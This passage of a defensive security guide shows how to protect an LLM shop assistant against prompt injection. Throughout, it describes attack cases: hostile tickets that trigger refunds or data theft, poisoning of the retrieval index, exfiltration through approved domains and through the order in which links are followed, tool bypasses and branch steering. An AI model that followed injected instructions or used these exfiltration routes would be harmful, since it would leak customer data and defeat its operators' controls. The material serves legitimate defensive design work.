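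The case against treating the model as a security boundary is also strong. A boundary has to hold when the attacker chooses the input, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Five weeks later, Anthropic's table showed a stronger attacker succeeding on 91 percent of coding attempts against Opus 5 without probes. Cherny may well have been right about the comparison with earlier models, but a team that had relied on it to protect an important tool would still have been vulnerable.

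A developer can explain why a parameterised query will never treat input as a command, but nobody can currently give a similar explanation for a language model. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C warns customers about any product that claims to "stop" it.

These positions are compatible, because the value of a low success rate depends on how much damage one success can do. Suppose attackers send the shop 1,000 hostile tickets, each with a 1 percent chance of triggering a refund of at most $50. The expected loss is at most $500, and a model ten times as robust would reduce that to $50. The better model saves money, and the shop can decide how much risk to accept. If the assistant could instead export the whole customer database, the first success would do most of the damage. Assuming the tickets succeed independently,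 at least one would almost certainly succeed at a 1 percent rate, and a model ten times as robust would still leave about a 63 percent chance of losing the database.

The team should therefore choose a robust model, but also prevent untrusted text from influencing actions the team must keep control of, using restrictions that work whatever the model does. If the product cannot work with such restrictions and the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that it may not be a good use for a language model.

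## Limiting what a manipulated model can reach and do

Suppose a hostile ticket has just persuaded the shop's assistant to work for a thief. What the shop loses now depends on which records the assistant can read, which tools it can call and where it can send text, and the application team decides most of this. The team can prepare in three steps:

1. List what the model reads, what it can access, and what it can send or change.
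2. Remove everything the task doesn't need.
3. Enforce limits on the rest in ordinary code outside the model.

Taking the steps in this order saves work because the team doesn't have to limit a tool it has already removed. All three steps apply least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task needs.

### Listing what the model can reach

OWASP suggests asking what the model can "read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges". Teams can easily overlook the question of privileges. If the assistant connects to the order database through one account that can read every order, it has the shop's privileges even when an anonymous visitor is using it.

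OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can do before another, independent decision is needed. The table applies both ideas to the shop's original design, with an invented refund limit of £5,000.

| Question | Original assistant | Worst result before anyone else decides |
|---|---|---|
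| What does it read? | Customers' messages, all tickets, help pages, order records | Anyone who can write to support can give it instructions |
| What can it access? | Every customer's tickets and orders, through a shared account | It reveals any customer's address and purchases |
| What can it send or change? | Refunds of up to £5,000, email to any address, links and images in its answers | It pays a thief or sends customer data to one |

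An approval step limits only the action it covers. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads sensitive customer cases and drafts replies for somebody to approve. Approval controls which replies the agent sends, but the agent has already read the cases and may be able to disclose them through another permitted route.

### The lethal trifecta

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous in combination than separately. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: exposure to hostile content, which supplies the attacker's instructions; access to private data; and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

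One tool can supply all three. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that could read public bug reports, access private code and publish proposed changes. An attacker could file a bug report with hidden instructions that make the agent copy private code into a public proposal.

Removing the outgoing channel is usually easier than removing access to outside content or private data, because an assistant that lacks either of those is often useless. OpenAI took this approach in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that began rolling out in June 2026. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the setting restricts outgoing network requests using rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. Injected text can still make an answer wrong when the setting is on.

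The trifecta is a test for data theft only. An attacker who wants an undeserved refund doesn't need the assistant to read private data or send it anywhere. The test also has to cover all of a product's tools together, so a product that passes can later fail because someone has connected a calendar.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

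- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

In Meta's example, a spam message instructs an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer can remove untrusted input (A) by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or private data (B) by running it without real data. To remove unrestricted external communication (C), the developer can limit the assistant to trusted recipients or have the user check each draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it might search the web with no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

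The shop's assistant has all three properties. It needs A and B because it has to read messages from the public and look up orders, so under the rule a person should supervise every refund and email.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats each property as either present or absent, so a team could reduce the possible damage a thousandfold without changing its score. A £5 refund counts the same as a £5,000 one, and access to one customer's orders counts the same as access to the whole database.

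The rule also applies to one session at a time, but hostile text can remain in an agent's memory or a search index and return in a later session. It depends on correctly judging which inputs are trustworthy, and even a trusted sender can unknowingly forward a malicious message.

Meta also says that the rule does not deal with an agent's ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its answers, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It is most useful for quickly rejecting designs before anyone spends time on details.

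### Removing what the task does not need

The shop's assistant sends email so that customers get confirmations and return labels. It doesn't need to write to arbitrary addresses or compose its own messages, so the team can replace the email tool with one that only sends three fixed templates to the address on the customer's account. A manipulated assistant could then send a customer an unwanted return label, but it could not email the customer list to a thief.

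Old tickets contain solutions that the help pages lack, but also phone numbers, addresses and any text an attacker has put in them. The team could remove other customers' tickets from the index and ask support staff to turn common solutions into help pages. This takes staff time, and the assistant will answer some unusual questions less well.

OWASP's *General controls* notes that users and administrators have an incentive to leave permissions broad, because working out what an agent needs takes time and a wrong guess makes tasks fail. It recommends at least giving the most dangerous permissions, such as running commands, to separate agents. Someone then has to choose the right agent for each task, and may pick the most powerful one for convenience.

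### Acting with the user's own rights

A model can ignore a rule in its system prompt, so the remaining access needs limits that the model cannot bypass. OWASP recommends placing a separate program between the agent and its tools to permit or refuse each call. If that program fails, the agent should lose its access until the program works again.

The most important limit is usually that the assistant acts only with the rights of the person it is serving. For the shop, this means sending the identity from the customer's login with every request to the order system, as AWS recommends. The model never supplies the identity, so text in a ticket cannot change it.

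A vulnerability notice from the security company Tenable describes a chatbot that lacked this check. Yuma AI sells the chatbot, and several online shops use it. Without logging in, anyone could give it a customer's email address or order number and receive that customer's purchases and delivery address. An attacker didn't have to manipulate the model, because the chatbot accepted either one as proof of identity.

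Checking a user's identity correctly doesn't prevent misuse when the user has more rights than the task needs. Suppose a support manager, who can read every ticket and refund any order, asks the assistant to summarise the day's tickets. If the assistant has the same rights, a hostile ticket could manipulate it into issuing refunds. OWASP therefore recommends also limiting access to what the current task requires. For a summary, the assistant needs permission to read the tickets but not to issue refunds.

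### Checking permissions at retrieval

Retrieval needs the same rule, enforced by a permission filter that runs before any passage reaches the model. The filter prevents leaks and also limits whom an attacker can target. In the original design, a thief's ticket could appear while the assistant was helping somebody else. If the assistant retrieves only the tickets of the customer who is asking, the thief's ticket appears only in the thief's own session. The thief could already type the same instructions there, and that session can reach only the thief's own orders.

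The filter can fail if other parts of the system store text across users. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that memories can mix information from different people, and that embeddings, the numerical representations used for search, can reveal information by showing which texts are close together. A saved answer also bypasses the filter if the application reuses it for a customer who doesn't have access to the documents it was based on.

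### Protecting the retrieval index

A permission filter controls who can read a document but doesn't check whether its content is trustworthy. Every customer is allowed to read the help pages, so the filter lets a poisoned help page through to all of them.

An attacker can poison an index with very little text. Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, inserted five malicious passages for each question they targeted into collections of millions of texts. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 percent of the time. One part of each passage resembled the question so that the search would select it, and the other part made the false answer seem well supported. The collection's size offered little protection because the search picks only the few passages closest to the question.

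The team should therefore control who can add to the index. The shop could accept only help pages that a second employee has reviewed. It could also store the author and date with each passage so that staff can find and delete everything a compromised account added. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend restricting sources to an approved list and checking for outdated documents.

These measures work poorly for material that the public writes. If the shop adds product reviews, it can't screen out every dishonest author. It can keep reviews in a separate index and withhold the refund tool from any assistant that reads them, but a false review can still mislead a customer.

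### Narrow tools

A narrow tool does one thing and accepts only the information it needs. A broad refund tool might accept any order number, amount and bank account. A narrower one accepts an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code then checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, is still within the return period and has not already been refunded. The code takes the amount from the order and refunds the card used to pay for it.

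The model now proposes a refund, and the shop's records determine whether one is due. A thief needs a genuine purchase to attack the tool and can get back only what they paid. They can still falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, as they could to an employee.

A tool labeled read-only may still allow other operations. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* demonstrates an attack in which a malicious support ticket made an agent leak credentials through a supposedly read-only database tool. A flaw in the tool let database commands bypass the restriction. A safer design also gives the tool a database account that has no write permission and cannot see the tables that hold credentials.

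Two tools may also give a model access to the same data. Google's coding product Antigravity blocked its file reader from opening certain protected files. Willison reports that when researchers planted instructions on a web page, the agent read a protected file by running a command instead, then sent the credentials to an attacker's site. The application team has to protect the file itself, because a restriction on one tool doesn't apply to others.

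Checks on a tool's inputs also do little to catch actions outside the agent's task. OpenAI describes an agent for paying invoices that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task, so that a new commitment needs separate approval.

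### What a refund limit saves

A spending limit restricts the damage from calls that pass every other check. Suppose attackers send the original assistant 100 hostile tickets a month, each with a 1 percent chance of obtaining a wrongful refund. The expected number of wrongful refunds is 100 × 0.01, or one a month.

| Design | Chance per ticket | Largest refund | Expected monthly loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
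| Original | 1% | £5,000 | £5,000 | |
| More robust model | 0.5% | £5,000 | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Refund cap | 1% | £50 | £50 | £4,950 |
| Both | 0.5% | £50 | £25 | £4,975 |

The cap saves almost twice as much as halving the attackers' success rate. Once the cap is in place, the more robust model saves only another £25 a month on refunds.

The calculation assumes that every successful attacker gets only one refund, the largest available. It also assumes that attackers send the same number of tickets after the change and that the cap always works. It doesn't require tickets to succeed independently of each other, because the table shows only averages.

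The assumption of one refund per ticket is the easiest to break. If a manipulated assistant can issue 100 refunds of £50, the loss is £5,000 again. OWASP recommends cumulative limits for this reason, with a record of what the agent has already done. The shop could limit each customer's total refunds, and also the assistant's daily total in case a thief opens many accounts. A thief could use up the daily limit to block honest customers' refunds, so requests above it should go to staff instead of failing.

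Checking refunds above the cap also costs money. Suppose 200 honest refunds a month exceed £50 and each takes £4 of staff time to check. The checks would cost £800 a month and reduce the net saving to £4,150. Even if the more robust model cost nothing, the cap would save more until staff had to check more than about 612 refunds a month.

The comparison covers only refund money. The cap doesn't change how often attackers succeed, so it has no effect on other harms. If one success could expose the addresses of 20,000 customers, the expected exposure would be 20,000 addresses a month with or without the cap. A model that is twice as robust would halve that number. Restricting each session to the logged-in customer's orders would prevent the exposure, as long as the restriction works.

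### Handling the model's output safely

Output encoding stops a program from treating the model's text as code. Before displaying an answer on a web page, the application replaces characters that have a special meaning in the page's code, so a script in the answer appears as harmless text. Encoding text for a web page does not protect a database, which needs parameterised queries, or a command line, which needs a third method.

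Encoding also doesn't fully protect a product that deliberately displays links and images. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and Willison reports that these emails could contain images from external websites. When the user opened such an email, the request for the image could send an attacker a download link for the user's files, even though no outsider received the email. The shop can avoid this by displaying plain text and adding links itself, from a list of its own pages.

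### Restricting outgoing connections

A network rule can block every connection except those to approved addresses. This works whichever tool starts the connection, but the approved addresses need as much care as the rule. Four cases that Willison describes show how a list can fail:

- Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, could connect to Anthropic's own API. Researchers made it upload the user's files there using the attacker's account key, so the attacker could collect them.
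- Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.
- Antigravity's default list included a public service that records incoming requests for whoever sets up a page there.
- Claude's web tool refused addresses that the model had composed itself, but followed links on pages it had already visited. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the model spelled out the user's name by following them.

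Each company's rule worked as written, but data still left through an approved route. In the last case, the attacker could learn the data from which links the model followed, without needing the model to write it down. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches.

A shorter list is therefore safer, and the best list for the shop's assistant probably contains only the model provider and the shop's own order and email systems. Even then, the team should allow the software to use only one specified account key with the provider.

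### Sandboxing and the July 2026 retailer case

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code, with its own files and limited network access. It matters most for agents that write and run programs, because nobody can list in advance everything a program might do. If the sandbox contains no passwords or customer data and cannot connect to other systems, a malicious program inside it can steal little and cannot spread.

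Sandboxes fail when they contain more than the team intended, such as a password the agent needed for one task, or when a flaw lets code escape. There may also be no sandbox. OpenAI points out that the software connecting a model to its tools does not provide isolation by itself.

*Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) reports that Rein Security, a security vendor, found a series of weaknesses in a major retailer's shopping assistant. Rein says the attack began with a prompt injection through the product comparison feature and ended with its researchers running their own code on the retailer's backend. Rein also says that it told the retailer on March 13 and that the weaknesses were still there on July 16.

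Rein has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells software that monitors and controls agents while they run. It raised $25 million in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). The case is still a useful warning for the shop, because comparing products looks like one of the safest things an assistant can do. If the account is correct, the serious damage came from what the model was connected to. A shopping assistant rarely needs to run code, so the first remedy to consider is removing that ability. If the feature does need it, for example to calculate prices, the code should run in a sandbox without access to the retailer's systems.

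### Human approval

When an action is too dangerous to automate and too useful to remove, a person can approve it. OWASP describes four levels of control: the agent acts alone, the user can cancel, the user has to approve, or only a person can start the action. The software has to block the agent from continuing without any required approval. OWASP also recommends tying each approval to the exact details of the action, so approval for a £60 refund to one card should not work for £600 or another card.

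People who have approved many harmless requests tend to approve the next one without thinking. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission as it went. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it.

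Anthropic compared human reviewers with auto mode, its automatic reviewer, which would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to publish the comparison, but the human result is striking by itself. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but gives an example that might defeat both. A software package's instructions could tell the agent to download files before running a test. The command would look ordinary because the harmful code is inside the program it downloads.

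If the shop's staff were no better at spotting fraud than those developers were at spotting dangerous commands, requiring their approval for every refund would reduce the expected loss only from £5,000 to £4,320. Staff who see a few large refunds a day, with the order record beside each one, may do much better, but the study didn't test that.

The shop can keep approval rare, and therefore useful, by letting refunds up to £50 go through automatically and sending only larger ones to staff. The approval screen should show the order history from the shop's own database and omit the assistant's account of why the refund is urgent, since a thief may have written it. A customer can sensibly confirm a change to their own delivery address, but a larger refund needs staff approval because the person requesting it may be a thief.

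### Design patterns that separate planning from untrusted text

The controls so far limit each action. A team can also design the whole agent so that untrusted text never influences which actions it takes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

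| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, unless the user is the attacker |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document |
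| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify the text that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task before reading untrusted text | Falsify the values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message from the model's input before a later step | Influence the steps before its removal |

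The shop could use several of these. An action selector suits customers who want to track a parcel, print a return label or speak to an employee. Map-reduce suits the manager's daily summary, with a separate copy of the model sorting each ticket into a category. Malicious instructions in a ticket could put that ticket in the wrong category but couldn't affect the others.

A drawback of all the patterns is that the agent cannot change its plan in response to what it reads. If a note in a ticket says that the customer has moved, an employee would check the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan would continue with the old one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain the trade-offs through ten example applications but do not measure the patterns on a benchmark, so their paper does not show how large the trade-offs are.

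### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", develops the idea of writing a program first, and comes with measurements. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund the item in their latest ticket. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the customer's request, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the latest ticket, finds the order number in it and requests a refund.
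2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the ticket.
3. A second model with no tools reads the ticket and returns an order number.
4. The interpreter labels this number with its origin, the ticket, and keeps the label attached to anything the program calculates from it. Labels also record who may see each value.
5. Before the refund, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policies. One policy might require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

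If the ticket contains an instruction to email the customer database to a thief, the database isn't sent, because the program has no step that would send it and the model that read the instruction has no tools. If the ticket gives another customer's order number, the policy blocks the refund.

Untrusted text cannot add steps to the program, and data cannot go anywhere the policies forbid. Both guarantees hold whatever the second model outputs, provided the interpreter has no flaws and the policies are correct.

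On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task, which makes each request slower and more expensive. Losing seven percentage points is modest for an agent that makes bank transfers, but it may be too much for a team whose customers already complain that the assistant can't help them.

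Some attacks still work against CaMeL. It protects actions and data flows but not the truth of a text, so a hostile document can still make a summary false. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program loads an image from an outside server once for every item in a private list, the server's owner can count the items. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if the policies are too strict, CaMeL will ask users for approval so often that users stop reading the requests.

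CaMeL is also limited in a public shop because it trusts the user's request. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it, but a shop's customer may be the thief and can ask the planning model directly for a refund that isn't due. Only the policies and the refund tool's own checks can stop that.

CaMeL and the design patterns are methods for developers who control the software around the model. Willison notes that neither helps people who connect tools to a ready-made assistant themselves.

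### Successors in 2026

CaMeL is hard to apply to an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this method kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, so it lost far more performance than CaMeL did on AgentDojo.

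They also identified a new attack, "branch steering". The attacker can't add a step to the plan but can change what is on the screen, for example with a fake button, so that the agent takes a branch meant for a different situation. The shop would face a similar problem if its plan included a refund whenever a ticket reports a broken item. A false ticket would select the refund branch without containing any instructions.

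Other recent guidance takes a looser approach to separation that reduces the agent's permissions as it reads. OWASP recommends removing the agent's ability to write, read sensitive data or send anything out when untrusted content enters a task. Google similarly recommends adapting an agent's privileges to the user's request and to trusted information about the situation. This approach is easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL, and it lets the agent revise its plan. However, it blocks only the capabilities the team remembered to switch off, and an agent that has to act on what it has just read will lose the permission it needs.

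### The shop assistant redesigned

The shop doesn't need CaMeL, because its customers ask for only a few things and ordinary code can check each one. The redesign changes six parts.

| Part | New design | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | The assistant retrieves only the logged-in customer's own | Put instructions in their own tickets |
| Orders | The order system uses the identity from the login | Read their own orders |
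| Refunds | Code checks that a refund is due and pays the original card; staff approve anything above £50 or the cumulative limits | Lie about a purchase to obtain a small refund |
| Email | Three templates, sent to the address on the account | Trigger unwanted messages to themselves |
| Answers | Plain text, with links only to the shop's pages | Make the assistant write something false or offensive in their own session |
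| Help pages | A second employee reviews each change | Mislead customers, if both employees miss the problem |

Under the Rule of Two, this assistant still has all three properties. It reads messages from the public, uses private order data and makes small refunds without supervision. A strict reading would require approval for every refund. The shop could reasonably decide otherwise, since an attacker can reach only their own data and a limited amount of money. It should record that decision and the limits it depends on, because raising the refund cap to £500 for the Christmas season would change that decision.

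Someone who steals a customer's password gets the same access as the customer, including the order history and delivery address. The shop's website has this risk with or without an assistant, so the remedy is a stronger login.

The support manager's version needs a separate design because it has to read everyone's tickets. It can have read access but no refund or email tools, and it can display its summaries as plain text. A hostile ticket could still distort a summary or hide another customer's complaint, so the manager should open the original ticket before acting on anything important.

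## Filtering, testing and incident response in operation

The redesigned assistant still reads whatever customers write, so some hostile text will reach it every day. The application team can filter that text, limit how often anyone can attempt an attack, and keep records that show what happened when one gets through.

### What the application's own filters inspect

A filter is usually a small model that scores how much a piece of text resembles an attack. The application reacts when the score passes a threshold. A team can put filters in three places:

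- Between the user and the model, a filter checks typed messages for direct injections and jailbreaks.
- Between the tools and the model, it checks tickets, help pages and database records for indirect injections.
- After the model, it checks answers and proposed tool calls before they reach a customer or a tool.

The provider may run its own classifiers at the same points, but the team knows what a normal answer looks like in its shop, so it can block, for example, any answer that contains an email address other than the customer's own. Even an exact rule like this has gaps, because a manipulated model could write "at" instead of the @ sign. Checking answers also makes customers wait, since the application must hold back the text until the check finishes.

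Choosing a filter by its published score can be a serious mistake. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 filters on three sets of material. One set, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu hid attacks in its product names, which marketplace sellers can write. The table shows four of the filters. Liu set each threshold so that 1 percent of harmless texts raised an alarm, except in the last column, which uses each filter's default threshold.

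| Filter | Attacks caught: emails, tables and code (BIPIA) | Attacks caught: office, travel and banking agents (AgentDojo) | Attacks caught: customer service (τ-bench) | Harmless customer-service texts flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% |

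PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which explains its high score on that test. On AgentDojo, it flagged the message "Password updated." as an attack. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that resembles what agents read, did best on both agent tests. A team should therefore test a filter on its own tickets and order records before buying it. Liu used only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts to a particular filter would get more past it.

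Willison calls a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks "effectively worthless" because an attacker can keep trying until one works. That is right for a system in which one successful attack exposes every customer's data, but too strong for the redesigned shop, where the filter makes successful attacks rarer and the refund cap limits what each one can cost.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them hostile. A filter catches 95 percent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

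- Real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95.
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999.
- Total: 1,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 9 percent, are real.

The filter is accurate on both honest and hostile requests, but honest requests outnumber hostile ones 999 to 1, so if it wrongly flags even a small share of them, most of its alarms will be false.

If the shop blocks every flagged request, it turns away more than ten honest customers for each attack it stops. If employees review each flagged request for two minutes, the reviews take over 36 hours of staff time a day, and with so many false alarms, reviewers will probably start to skim.

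The team can raise the threshold or send flagged requests to a slower, more careful second check. The table compares these options using invented error rates.

| Setting | Attacks caught | Honest requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Original filter, then a second check that clears 95% of false alarms and five real ones | 90 | 50 | 64% |

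The second check looks better here, but helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Better training examples can also reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a detector trained with harmless counterparts of the attacks, including harmless text that looks like an attack. In applications that were not in its training data, it flagged a median of 10 percent of these look-alikes, compared with 94 percent for a detector with standard training.

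False alarms matter less when the response to an alarm is less disruptive. The shop could keep answering the customer in a flagged conversation but disable the refund tool and send any refund request to staff. If one in 20 honest customers wants a refund and every attacker does, staff would see about 145 cases a day instead of 1,094.

The calculation assumes one check per request. If an assistant reads five documents per request and the filter checks each one, a 1 percent false-alarm rate per document would flag about 4,900 harmless requests a day at least once. In Liu's AgentDojo test, PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of harmless tool outputs by default, which interrupted 59.8 percent of tasks.

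### How often attacks turn up in real use

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of requests that are hostile. Two large measurements of the rate of indirect injection differ by a factor of about a thousand.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a mostly academic team, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. The largest group of injections tried to make models produce garbage, and many others told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 of about 15,300 injections tried to extract secrets or system prompts, mainly from customer-support agents. Most of the text was copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of the injections.

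*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1 percent of 196,682 real résumés. Over 90 percent of the injections contained no instructions, only additions such as a list of skills in white text on a white background. The recruiting software company hireEZ supplied the résumés, co-wrote the paper and uses the detectors in its own product, so it benefits if customers think the problem is serious.

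With the filter from the example, about 49 percent of alarms would be real at the résumé rate and less than 0.1 percent at the web rate. A shop's rate is probably closer to the résumé rate when a successful lie earns the writer money, but neither study measured customer service. The team has to estimate its own rate by reviewing a random sample of requests, including ones the filter passed.

Prompt injection attacks on web pages seem to be increasing from a low level. Google, which sells AI models that read web pages, repeated a scan of archived pages and found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude experiments or pranks. Google discarded most of its initial matches because they came from harmless material, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

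Security vendors report more serious cases but give no rates. Zscaler documented two campaigns against AI agents, one of them a payment scam disguised as software documentation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals advertising injection tools on closed forums. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Their reports are good evidence that criminals are interested, but they don't show how often a shop will be attacked.

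Ordinary companies can be a source of injections too. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud used prompts to request local data from AI agents as an anti-abuse measure, and has said it will stop.

Prompt injection ranks higher in expert opinion than in incident records. OWASP's August 2026 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications puts it first, but *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful injections reach public databases because teams work hard to prevent them. That may be true, but the records would also be consistent with practitioners overestimating the threat or victims failing to notice attacks.

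### What to log, and what logging costs

Victims are more likely to miss an attack if they keep poor records. Microsoft (2026), which sells security tools, warns that attempts to reach sensitive information can go unnoticed without logging. Most of the records below come from the Coalition for Secure AI's (CoSAI) *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
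|---|---|
| Time, user and session | Who was affected, and in what order? |
| Messages and the model's exact output | What did the customer see? |
| Retrieved passages and their versions | Where did the hostile text come from? |
| Tool calls with parameters and results | What did the assistant actually do? |
| Approvals, with the details shown to the approver | What did the person think they were approving? |
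| Versions of the model, system prompt and filters | Did something change before the incident? |
| Tokens used and response time | Is someone copying the model or running up the bill? |

It is important to record the model's exact output because the model may answer the same question differently next time, so the team cannot count on recreating it. The record also needs each tool call's parameters, since the entry "called the refund tool" could describe either a £10 refund or an attempt at £5,000.

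A full log is also a privacy risk, since it collects addresses, complaints and order details that the shop's access rules normally keep apart. Attackers already look for this kind of text. The security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake secrets, and attackers used some of those sent to three providers, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Some of the stolen prompts had been flagged for zero data retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosting companies, then dropped the three providers (The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026)).

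The shop can reduce the risk by removing card numbers before it stores anything, restricting who can read conversations, and deleting full text after, say, 30 days while keeping tool calls and version numbers for longer. It can also store a reference to a ticket instead of another copy, but if someone can edit the ticket later, the reference has to identify the exact version the model read. If the retention period is short, the shop may discover an attack only after it has deleted the evidence.

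### Rate and spending limits

Usage limits rely on counting, so they work regardless of what the model writes. Suppose someone needs a million answers to copy the behaviour of a model the shop has fine-tuned. At 200 requests a day, collecting them would take one account 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. It would take 100 accounts 50 days, so the shop also has to limit new accounts and look for groups of accounts that send similar questions.

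A limit on the number of requests controls cost only if the size of each request is also limited. At an assumed price of £2 per million tokens, 200 requests of 500,000 tokens each would cost £200. If the application limits each request to 20,000 tokens, the 200 requests cost at most £8. The application team should count the tokens from every step, because a single message can make an agent call its tools and the model many times.

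A thousand accounts could still cost the shop £8,000 a day, so it also needs a total daily budget. An attacker could exhaust that budget to shut the assistant down. The shop can reserve part of the budget for customers with a recent order, and offer everyone else an ordinary help-page search and a contact form.

### Testing the whole application

A provider's test shows how a model behaved with the provider's prompts, tools and attacks. It does not cover the shop's refund code, its retrieval filter or the account that connects the assistant to the order database. As OWASP writes, "The model is not the system." A model could get a perfect score even if the order system accepted any customer number it received.

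The shop can test its own application in seven steps:

1. Write down the outcomes that must never happen, such as showing one customer another's address or refunding an order twice.
2. Build a copy of the complete application with invented customers, orders and payments.
3. Replace the model with a script that makes the worst possible tool calls. If a forbidden refund or disclosure still happens, a limit outside the model has failed.
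4. Put the real model back and send attacks through every route an outsider can use, including chat, tickets, delivery notes and product names.
5. Judge success by what changed in the order and payment systems, as well as by what the assistant wrote.
6. Send ordinary requests too, and count how many the filters block or the assistant fails to complete.
7. Record the attacks, settings and versions with the results.

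The third step needs only a few runs, because ordinary code should behave the same way each time. The fourth step needs many more. The team would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to be 95 percent confident that attacks succeed less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The team should group similar attacks and report how many different kinds it tried, rather than count each repeat as an independent attempt.

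### When to test again

OWASP's advice to retest after changes to prompts, tools or sources applies to changes by the provider too.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Provider updates the model or its safeguards | All attacks and ordinary requests |
| New system prompt | All attacks and ordinary requests |
| New tool or wider permission | The worst-case script, then attacks aimed at that tool |
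| New retrieval source | Attacks placed in that source, and access by the wrong customer |
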